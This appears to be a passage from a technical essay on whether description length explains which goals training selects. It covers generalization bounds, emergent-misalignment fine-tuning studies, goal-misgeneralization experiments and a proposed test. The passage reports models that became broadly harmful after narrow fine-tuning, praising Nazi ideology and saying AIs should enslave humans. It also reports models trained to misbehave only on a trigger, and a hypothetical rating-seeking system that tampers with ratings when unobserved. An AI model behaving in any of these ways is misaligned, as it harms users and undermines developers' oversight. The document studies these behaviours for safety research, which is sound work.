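The LLaMA2 bounds use 1.2 trillion tokens and two bits per weight. The larger model predicts text better but has a worse bound because it takes about ten times as many bits to store, which makes the square-root term in the bound about 3.2 times larger.

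Counting tokens also changes what the guarantee covers. It covers how well the model would predict if the next token in each context from the data were drawn again, but not how well it would predict in new contexts. The guarantee still requires some generalization, because many contexts have several plausible continuations, especially at the start of a sentence. It is also more than a guarantee about word frequencies. The best bound for a model that only counts which words follow which was 10.5 bits, and counting longer runs of words made the bound worse because there were more counts to store.

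### Fewer bits per parameter

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound with an inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies. The new bound depends on C, roughly the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Its largest term grows with C, while the largest term in the earlier bound grows with √C, which is much larger than C when C is far below 1.

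They studied Pythia models at the point in training where each had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. With three bits per parameter, C is about 1/9. They estimate the typical size of each term for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

| Part of the gap between training loss and the bound | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C times the loss from guessing (about 11 nats) | 1.22 |
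| cost of mixing in random guesses, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| loss added by rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| total | 1.8 |

The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8, well below the 11 nats from guessing.

The two largest terms don't shrink as models grow if bits per parameter and tokens per parameter stay the same. Finzi and colleagues argued that the information in a model grows more slowly than its parameter count, but they estimated that information from the area under the learning curve, a method that doesn't provide a code for the model.

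Requential coding does provide one. Qiu and colleagues used it to describe models trained on 20 tokens per parameter in about one bit per parameter, and larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. Putting one bit per parameter into the formula above reduces the two largest terms to about 0.38 and 0.26 nats. Qiu and colleagues' bounds were tighter than those from a hypothetical method that stores each weight in four bits without losing accuracy, and they improved with model size.

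The guarantee covers the student network that the code describes, not its teacher. Encoding a large model this way would take an impossibly long time, but the bound only requires that a short enough code exists.

Qiu and colleagues also used the bound to predict overfitting. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the growth in its description length eventually outweighed that improvement. The best guarantee came after about one pass through the data.

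### Compressing only what fine-tuning adds

A pretrained model can be part of the code, so that only the change to its weights during fine-tuning needs describing. In the 2023 work, Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The upper bound on the error was 35% when training started from the pretrained weights and 72%, which is worse than guessing, when it started from random weights.

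In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the method to training in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. They treated each prompt as a data point. Because the model's answers are partly random, they also treated the random numbers used to generate an answer as an input, so the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, those numbers and the network.

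They first trained a teacher with many adjustable weights by reinforcement learning. They then trained a student to imitate it using a very small update to the same base model, Qwen3.5-4B, and rounded each number in the update to one of five values. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy.

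On the 456,285 mathematics problems, the part of the gap that depends on description length was 7 to 8 percentage points. By the formula, this corresponds to an update of very roughly 6,000 to 8,000 bits, or about a kilobyte. A large change in a pretrained model's behavior can therefore have a very short description, although these updates improved task accuracy and were not designed to change goals.

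Training the small update directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, gave bounds that were 15% lower on average. Both methods could choose from the same set of small updates, which the Occam bound treats identically, but they found updates of different quality. The bound applies to a network after it has been found and doesn't give the probability that a particular kind of training will find it. The first GPT-2 result also illustrates this, since the researchers got a short description by preventing the model from learning a long one. The results for normally trained models are better evidence that ordinary training produces compressible networks. But they don't include a comparison with networks that fit the data equally well and have longer descriptions, so they don't show that training favors shorter descriptions.

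### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues show how a preference for short rules can cause failures when that assumption doesn't hold. Suppose the task is to recognize strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training data are all the binary strings of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits every example and may be shorter than the general rule, but it rejects 000111.

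They tested this with two ways of solving nested arithmetic problems in which only the last digit counts, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). A chain-of-thought model writes every step into one growing text and can read all of it. A recursive model starts a new text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. The chain-of-thought model can therefore learn shortcuts that use text from outside the current subproblem, such as copying a number that happens to equal the answer in training.

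Both kinds of model used the same six-layer transformer and learned from the same calculations. The longest calculation in training took 595 tokens.

| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3–5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can imitate the recursive rule with only a constant factor more parameters. Within the training range, the Occam bounds for the two therefore differ by little more than that factor.

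They also prove that a shorter shortcut must fail on some input. Suppose a rule that reads the whole text fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. This rule must get at least one subproblem from its training data wrong when that subproblem appears by itself. Otherwise it would itself be a fitting rule that needs only the subproblem, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem helps explain how a learner that prefers short rules could fail, but the transformers in the experiment were trained by ordinary methods, so their failure does not show that description length determined which rule they learned.

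A long description may even help a network transfer to other tasks, because a network that has extracted more structure has more to reuse. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines epiplexity as the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, when the model has limited computing power. Those bits loosen the Occam bound, but the paper found that epiplexity correlates with performance outside the training distribution. It cautions that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any specific task, since the extracted structure may be irrelevant there.

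### Two goals with the same training error

Suppose the system that wants to help its users and the one that wants high ratings both behave correctly in all of 10,000 training episodes. Given the same world model, the first goal takes 500 bits to describe and the second takes 450 (both figures are invented). With δ at 0.05, the bound for networks without training errors limits their true error to 3.5% and 3.1%, respectively.

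The system that pursues high ratings gets the tighter guarantee, but neither guarantee covers situations where the two systems would behave differently. If training episodes never offer a chance to tamper with the ratings, this system could tamper whenever it later got the chance and still have a true error of zero. Even if one episode in a thousand offered that chance, tampering every time would add only 0.1 percentage points to its error, well within both limits. The bound also counts a disastrous action and a clumsy answer as equal mistakes.

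The 50-bit difference changes the guarantee by about a third of a percentage point. Under a literal 2^−L prior, the same 50 bits would favor the shorter description by 2^50 to 1, and a tight bound is not evidence for odds that large.

A guarantee for the new situations requires examples from them. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for a changed distribution that applies when researchers have new prompts from it, can check the answers, and use a network that was chosen without those prompts. This bound does not depend on description length. With 1,000 new prompts and many answers to each, the margin is about four percentage points for a network of any size.

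## Comparing narrow and general misalignment in fine-tuned models

Most of the experiments so far compare rules about digits, brackets or sums. Emergent misalignment, in which language models fine-tuned on harmful answers in one domain become harmful across many, allows a comparison closer to the argument about goals. A model that was harmful only in that one domain would also fit the training data. Researchers can build both versions and measure how they differ.

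### The effect and its controls

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer consisted of code with a security hole and no comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But its answers to ordinary questions included praise for Nazi ideology, illegal advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

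Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent behind the answers matters more than their content. The second result may not hold in every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated the test on a 14-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen. Misaligned answers made up 1.8–5.2% of the total after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

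The effect also appeared in a model that had only learned to predict text, so it does not depend on the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts failed to predict the results in a survey registered before they came out. They then used the effect to study inductive bias, asking why training finds the general solution when the narrow one would also work.

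### Forcing the narrow solution

Soligo and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless questions on topics such as medicine, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned models using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and bad advice on about 60% of medical ones.

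Mixing in good advice from other domains did not produce a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions. Models still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Reducing that share to about a twelfth removed the general misalignment, but the models then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The team succeeded by penalizing changes in other domains directly:

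1. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a similar question in another domain, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer.
2. Training lowered the cross-entropy loss on the bad medical answers.
3. At the same time, a penalty kept the model's predictions on the other domains close to those of the original model. The penalty was the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, multiplied by a constant.
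4. The team multiplied the learned change by larger and larger factors to see whether general misalignment reappeared.

With a weak penalty, general misalignment fell to zero but returned when the team scaled up the learned change in the last step, so the model had learned it in a suppressed form. The misalignment did not return when the penalty was stronger. The best narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

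Soligo and colleagues built narrow and general versions of three kinds of change to a 48-layer model, all at layer 24. One was a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers added to the model's internal signals. The other two were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. A higher rank allows a more complicated change.

### Measuring efficiency and stability

An efficient solution reaches a low loss with a small change to the model. To measure efficiency, the team scaled each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. They measured size by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the change. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions.

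To measure stability, the team replaced each learned change x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. At ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. If y has the same norm as x, so does x′, which means that the test changes the direction of x but not its size. At every noise level, and for all three kinds of change, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

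The team also started from a narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. Both the steering vectors and the adapters went back to general misalignment.

Some movement was to be expected, since the narrow solution minimizes the sum of the training loss and the penalty and will rarely be a minimum of the training loss alone. The direction of the movement is more informative, because training could have settled on a nearby solution that was still mostly narrow.

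The comparison of losses has a similar weakness, since a search under an extra constraint cannot reach a lower loss than the best unconstrained solution. The penalty can also interfere with learning. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), a KL penalty reduced general misalignment by about 95%, but it also prevented models from learning the harder versions of an artificial task that conflicted with their usual behavior. It did not seem to hinder learning on a more realistic task. The penalty, rather than narrowness, might therefore explain part of the narrow solution's higher loss. An equally strong penalty that did not discourage general misalignment would be a useful control, like the full-rank factorizations in the grokking experiments.

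In a final test, Soligo and colleagues compared how much the narrow and general changes, at the same norm, altered the model's predictions on text like its pretraining data. The general change altered them more. They take this as a sign that general misalignment lies along a direction that already had a large influence on the model's predictions. In slides from 2025, they said that this idea of influence is still poorly defined and that they had not run any pretraining experiments. They also cautioned that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalize.

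### From norm and noise to bits

All three measures apply to the change that fine-tuning makes, so they take the pretrained model as given. This suits the argument about goals, which concerns description length given the world model. But none of the measures gives a length in bits.

A norm can be converted to a description length only by choosing a code. Suppose the code treats each number in the change as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. At a fixed precision, a change of norm r then takes r²/(2σ² ln 2) more bits than no change. If, for illustration, the general solution had norm 2 and the narrow one norm 3, the narrow one would take 3.6 more bits with σ = 1 and 361 more with σ = 0.1. The general solution has the shorter description in both cases, but whether the difference is small or large depends on the code.

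A more stable change can be written with coarser numbers, which saves bits, as with local volume. But the effect of random noise depends on the average sensitivity across directions, while description length depends on the product of the sensitivities. Suppose one solution has a loss curvature of 1 in each of two directions, and another has curvatures of 1.99 and 0.01. Noise raises both losses equally on average, but the second solution takes about 2.8 fewer bits to describe.

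The noise test may also partly measure the same thing as the norm test. If the noise is as large as the change it is added to, a larger change receives more noise. The narrow solutions tend to need a larger norm, so they might look unstable simply because they are larger.

The link between influence on pretraining text and description length is only an analogy. An efficient code gives short codewords to the concepts a model uses often, so a widely used concept might take few bits to specify, like a low-numbered item in Carlsmith's database. But influence measures how much predictions change, not how often the model uses a concept. A direct test would compress the narrow and general changes until their losses had risen by the same amount, then compare the compressed sizes.

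### A check that sometimes misfires

The general solution also fits the training data better, which could explain the result without any preference for short descriptions. A narrow model has to check whether a question is medical. If it misses a medical question, it gives a low probability to the bad answer in the training data, and cross-entropy loss penalizes this heavily. A model that is harmful everywhere avoids this loss because it doesn't need the check.

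Suppose the general model encodes each bad answer in 200 bits. The narrow model takes 199 bits when its check works but 260 when it misses, which happens on 2% of the questions. Its average is

0.98 × 199 + 0.02 × 260 ≈ 200.2 bits.

The narrow model does better on 98% of the examples but has a higher average loss. Over 6,000 examples, the difference adds up to about 1,300 bits. An instruction to be harmful only on medical questions might take a few dozen bits, so the difference in fit would matter far more than the length of the condition.

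Such a check probably would not misfire often. Language models recognize medical questions easily, and a check that treated doubtful cases as medical would miss very few. There is also no reason to expect it to produce praise for dictators. However, a small adapter may not be able to use the model's ability to recognize medical questions. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the question is, so any check has to come from how later layers respond to them. A rank-32 adapter has more capacity to implement a condition, yet its narrow version also had a higher loss than its general version.

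Comparing the losses example by example would help to test whether misfires cause the narrow model's extra loss. If they do, a few examples should account for most of it. An even spread across examples would rule out this explanation.

The narrow solution may also take more examples to learn, because the model has to learn which inputs a conditional habit applies to, while a change of character applies to all of them. The narrow solution would then have a longer prequential code, even if the finished narrow model took no more bits to write down. GPT-4o wrote the bad answers under a short instruction to be subtly harmful, so a short description of a character may capture much of what they have in common, which could add to the general solution's advantage.

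Models trained on very small datasets, however, learned to give some bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned. This happened when the team trained a rank-1 adapter repeatedly on about four examples, or a rank-32 adapter on between 15 and 25. These models gave bad advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. With so few answers to encode, memorizing them may be simpler than changing the model's character. Whether training favours the general solution therefore depends on the amount of data.

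### Different schedules and matched answer lengths

A narrow solution might fit the data just as well, and ordinary training might reach it by another route. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one by varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, lowering the learning rate smoothly in some runs and repeatedly raising and lowering it in others.

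They then searched for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned in other domains. On the 24 original test questions, the largest gap in alignment was 16 or 17 points out of 100. On a set of 320 questions about harmful topics, it was about two points, so the larger gaps were probably noise. Runs that fitted the financial data better were generally more misaligned elsewhere.

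This supports the finding that narrow solutions are hard to reach without a penalty. It is a limited test of path dependence, though, because all the runs started from the same model, used the same data and ended with similar losses. Changing the learning rate also doesn't specifically favor narrow solutions.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment is reversible. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. This looked like a lasting preference for the aligned solution.

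But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice did misalign the model again, so the difference in length had made alignment look more durable than it was.

This shows that researchers should match the surface features of their datasets before treating a quick or lasting change as evidence of inductive bias. It does not undermine the return to general misalignment that Soligo and colleagues observed, because they removed a penalty without changing the medical data.

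### How general is the general solution?

These models give more harmful answers to prompts that resemble their fine-tuning prompts, so "harmful everywhere" is too strong a description. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested them on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the original model's internal signals for each prompt were from its average signals for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the rank correlation between this distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

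These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best correlation, although the pattern also appeared in many other layers. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves a model more freedom to give a harmful answer.

Zhang and colleagues found a weaker relationship for individual questions. The model's signals before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Which questions produce misaligned answers therefore depends partly on how the original model represents them.

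The format of the training data also affects general misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. General misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% across the rewritten datasets.

The different versions of general misalignment may not share one mechanism either. Soligo and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each model by subtracting its average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones. Models trained on different datasets had very similar directions, and removing one model's direction could realign another. Li and colleagues also found similar directions among models trained on different advice datasets, but not between models trained on advice and those trained on code. In one model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's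 own direction from it reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

The standard test hides many of these differences because it gives a single rate of misaligned answers to eight questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and compared each fine-tuned model with its original version, leaving out test questions from the domain of the training data.

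The single rate was a good guide to the overall amount of misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but not to the kind. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase from the original model. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions but had become more discriminatory. Susceptibility also varied widely, from an average increase of 0.57 in one model to 0.001 in another. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

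Several broad solutions fit the same narrow data, and they may differ in length, so a description-length test must specify which one "the general solution" refers to. The combined probability of the broad solutions could also be high even if none of them is especially short, as in Hubinger's reply about schemers.

### Traits that exist before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the source of the effect in a model before harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal signals reflected the supposed speaker. The directions of this difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated domains, including code.

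Removing these directions from the model's signals throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without fine-tuning. This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning uses something the model already has, at least in the one model Nadaf studied.

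But the removal also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the training domain, so it did not produce a narrow solution. Giving reckless advice on one subject may depend on the same trait as giving it on others.

Nadaf also tested whether the trait is easy to reach because it lies along a flat direction, where the weights can move a long way with little effect, but found no such direction. Along the weight directions that three misaligned models had in common, the total curvature was about seven times that along random directions. A small step there changes behaviour a lot, so a weight change with a small norm could be enough to produce the trait. By itself, this curvature would also make the local volume smaller and the description longer. The same solution could therefore rank differently by norm than by volume. However, Nadaf measured the curvature in the original model,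 so this result does not contradict the noise tests on fine-tuned ones.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such traits to their origin. They identified features (directions in a model's signals that correspond to recognizable patterns) that became stronger when four models were trained on harmful advice. Strengthening one of these features in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. Among a million web documents, those that activated the features most were often stories about villains and domination.

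Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause general misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The format or the machine-written style must therefore matter too. Human writing in question-and-answer format can also cause general misalignment. Zhang and colleagues showed this with chemistry answers from a public forum, and the most downvoted answers had a stronger effect than the most upvoted ones.

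Some researchers explain this by saying that fine-tuning selects a persona, a character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that this account does not predict how coherent the persona will be or whether it explains all of the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues also found that models instructed to act evil did not show the consistent link between distance and harm that fine-tuned models showed.

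### From traits to goals

Carlsmith argued that even a complicated goal may take few extra bits to pursue if the model already represents it. Emergent misalignment makes it a realistic possibility that the same is true of character traits, but the argument would apply to good traits and goals as well as bad ones.

The training data in these experiments contain harmful answers, so the narrow and general solutions are both misaligned and differ in how widely they produce harmful answers. The argument about scheming concerns an aligned model and a misaligned one that give the same good answers in training. No experiment described here compares two such models.

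These models also behave differently from a schemer, which would hide its aims during testing. They recommend crimes in answer to ordinary questions. Betley and colleagues describe the harm as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and Soligo and colleagues call it obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive. Domingues and colleagues did find more deception in every model, but they scored individual answers, which cannot show whether a model is planning to deceive its developers.

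If anything, the preference for the general solution might count against scheming. Training did not produce a model that behaves badly only under certain conditions, and a schemer's behavior is also conditional, since it cooperates during training and not afterwards. If conditional behavior is harder to learn, scheming might be harder to learn too. But a schemer could work out when to cooperate from its goal and its knowledge of the world, without storing a separate rule. Models can also learn conditional misalignment when the training data require it. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger.

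## Judging whether a measurement bears on which goals training selects

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent so that it collects more reward in a game or other environment. Researchers can use it to compare an intended goal with an unintended one that earns the same reward in training. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Experiments on goal misgeneralization show what a test of description length would have to control, though they did not measure description length themselves.

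### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going for the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

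Counting coins alone would have hidden this, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In the *CoinRun* (2023) version of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins in passing.

A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. More variety was needed in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner. Those agents kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

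Once some coins are placed elsewhere, going right earns less reward, so these results measure how much evidence it takes to overturn a preference, not the preference when both goals earn equal reward. They are still hard to explain with a counting argument alone, because a vast number of policies would fit the few randomized levels and ignore the coin in new ones, yet training did not find them.

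The results also don't show that agents went right because that goal has a shorter description. Langosco and colleagues point out that a proxy goal can also be easier to learn because the agent can achieve it more often. In another of their games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. After training in mazes where keys were scarce, agents in mazes with plenty of keys went out of their way to collect all of them, although they could use only half. A key may have a shorter description than an opened chest, but agents also come across keys sooner.

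### Is colour simpler than shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. One possible explanation is that colour is simpler than shape. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) gives that explanation for image classifiers whose training labels matched several cues equally well. It argues that simple cues such as colour have lower Kolmogorov complexity and that solutions based on them fill more of parameter space. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the order of preference is colour, scale, shape and orientation, whatever the architecture or training algorithm.

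The order is less stable in mazes. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, changing only the random seed within each experiment. Most of the first 100 agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

The likely reason is how the agents receive images. Each image arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid will also find a green line, while one that uses the red grid will miss the green line and find the yellow gem. In a test without background textures, agents that had to choose between a red line and a green one split roughly evenly. Part of the apparent preference for colour was therefore an arbitrary choice of grid.

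Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite order in their maze agents, whose later choices depended more on shape than on colour. A single intuitive ranking of the two goals would have been wrong for one set of agents. A test therefore has to measure the description length of each goal in the network and environment it uses.

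### Measuring two features separately

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) came close to such a test in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, but they studied features instead of goals. They measured the prequential code length of two features separately, then checked whether the lengths predicted which feature a network would use when both were available.

In their artificial task, a small network classified lists of ten numbers. The correct label depended on a target feature, such as whether the first number equalled the last. Initially, every training list with the target feature contained a 2 and no other list did, so checking for a 2 was a perfect shortcut. The team then replaced up to half of the data with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the target feature.

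When the target feature was the presence of a 1, it took 290 bits to encode, compared with 360 for the shortcut. The network no longer used the shortcut once 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. When the target feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, it took about 398,000 bits to encode, and the network still used the shortcut even when a large share of the data contradicted it.

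The 398,000 bits are about twice the length of a plain list of the 200,000 labels because the networks trained on the early blocks overfitted.

The team repeated the test with pretrained language models, fine-tuning them to recognize grammatical sentences. In one of 20 feature pairs, the target was subject-verb agreement and the shortcut was sentence length. The easier the target was to encode relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it relied on the target, with rank correlations ranging from −0.50 for GPT-2 to −0.82 for BERT. When the target was easier to encode than the shortcut, models learned it even without counterexamples. Marty and colleagues did not test training without counterexamples, which is the case most like the argument about goals because both features then fit the data perfectly.

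Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown that ease of encoding causes the choice.

### A test for two goals

In an invented example, an agent collects objects in a warehouse. The intended goal is to collect the kinds of object on a list. In training, a lamp lights exactly those objects, so an agent that collects whatever is lit earns the same reward. Afterwards the lamps light other objects. A test of which goal training selects, and whether description length explains it, would go as follows:

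1. Build two goals that earn equal reward in training. Both should earn full reward in every episode, because a small difference in reward could outweigh any difference in length. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. The proof does not say how often, which is what the test has to estimate.
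2. Measure the cost of each goal separately, starting from the same pretrained network. One copy trains in a warehouse where the lamps are random and only listed objects earn reward, another where only lit objects do. The two sets of episodes should match in length and appearance.
3. Record the prediction before training on the ambiguous task. It should state which goal will win, in roughly what share of runs, and what result would count against the theory. It should also include a rival prediction, such as that agents prefer the goal they can achieve sooner.
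4. Train on the ambiguous task with many seeds. Test each agent where the goals part, and score it on both.
5. Vary the cost of one goal while holding reward fixed. In the warehouse, coin tosses could decide whether each of *k* kinds of object is on the list, while colour decides for the rest. Each extra kind then adds about one bit to the list goal and nothing to the lamp goal.

Scoring both goals in step 4 distinguishes an agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this for a mouse in a maze that had to find cheese but could learn to head for a corner instead. When agents did badly at finding the cheese, they scored well on reaching the corner, so they could still navigate the maze.

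The scores also need a baseline. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object on about 20% of its trips, so they counted an object chosen 80% of the time as fully preferred. Without that baseline, a reader could mistake 80% for a weak preference.

Many studies fail step 4 because they count episodes instead of training runs. The 89% in the gem experiment measures how consistently the trained agents behaved. To find out how often training produces gem-seekers, researchers have to classify each agent and count the gem-seekers. Even then, results from 200 runs that start from one pretrained network apply only to that network, so the test should be repeated with others.

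Without step 5, the result is only a correlation. Lamps might win because they are bright, which would favour them just as much if the list were short. If their share of wins doesn't rise as the list gets longer, description length in that code does not drive the choice.

### What 200 seeds can resolve

Suppose the lamp goal wins in 140 of 200 runs, or 70%. The effective preference is the logarithm of the odds:

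log₂(70/30) ≈ 1.2 bits.

This is the difference in length that would produce such odds if training followed a literal 2^−L prior. The 95% confidence interval is 0.8 to 1.7 bits.

With 200 seeds, this method can't measure a preference larger than about 8 bits. If the lamp goal wins 199 runs, the estimate is log₂ 199, or 7.6 bits. If it wins all 200, the preference is probably at least 6 bits, but the result sets no upper limit, so it can't distinguish 8 bits from Carlsmith's 50. With a 50-bit preference, the longer goal would win about once in 2^50 runs. Each run in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so 2^50 such runs would take 86 billion years of processor time.

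A clear split is more informative when length has been measured independently. Suppose the lamp goal measured 50 bits shorter and still won only 70% of the runs. Training that followed the literal prior would almost never produce 60 losses. Either the measurement is wrong, or something else favours the list, or training responds to length with a strength β of only about 1.2/50 = 0.024.

Step 5 can estimate β without measuring a large difference, because the researcher adds the bits by construction:

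log₂(lamp wins / list wins) = β*k* + constant.

The constant absorbs brightness and everything else that stays the same as *k* changes. Suppose the goals win 100 runs each when *k* is 4, and the lamp goal wins 140 of 200 when *k* is 8. Four extra bits then moved the preference by 1.2 bits, so β is about 0.31, with a 95% range from 0.16 to 0.45. If the relationship stayed linear up to 50 bits, the odds in favour of the shorter goal would be somewhere between 230 to 1 and nearly 7 million to 1. Even with 400 runs in a well-run test, the ends of that range differ by a factor of almost 30,000, and the range doesn't account for any doubt about whether the relationship stays linear.

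### How the measures compare with 50 bits

The measures in this table have different requirements and fail in different ways, but almost all have errors or limits that matter at the scale of 50 bits.

| Measure | What it needs | What it is relative to | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in random networks | a task small enough to list the functions, and up to billions of networks | the architecture and the distribution of initial weights | ten billion samples can't reveal functions rarer than about 2^−33, and nothing is trained |
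| Prequential code length | repeated training on growing datasets | the learner, the data order and the block boundaries | better training technique shortened one code by 13,000 bits |
| Compressed weights | trained weights, a compressor and a loss tolerance | the compressor and the inputs that define the tolerance | compression can remove the part that separates two goals |
| Local volume | trained weights and many random directions | the prior over weights and the tolerance | an error of 0.001 bits per parameter is 31,000 bits in a model with 31 million |
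| LLC | a noisy random walk near the trained weights | the loss and the data | an error of 2 is worth 60 bits at a billion examples |
| Generalization bound | a short code for the network, fixed beforehand | the code and the source of the data | it limits the error of a network, not the odds of finding it |
| Norm and noise tests | narrow and general versions of one fine-tuned model | the pretrained model | they give no length in bits without a further choice of code |
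| Seed frequencies | hundreds of training runs | the whole training process | 200 runs can't resolve more than about 8 bits, and length is only one possible cause |

Even when both goals are measured in the same kind of network, the errors in the two measurements can differ by much more than 50 bits. Voita and Titov found code lengths more stable than the accuracy of ordinary classifiers trained on the same representations, but a stable measure can still be off by hundreds of bits.

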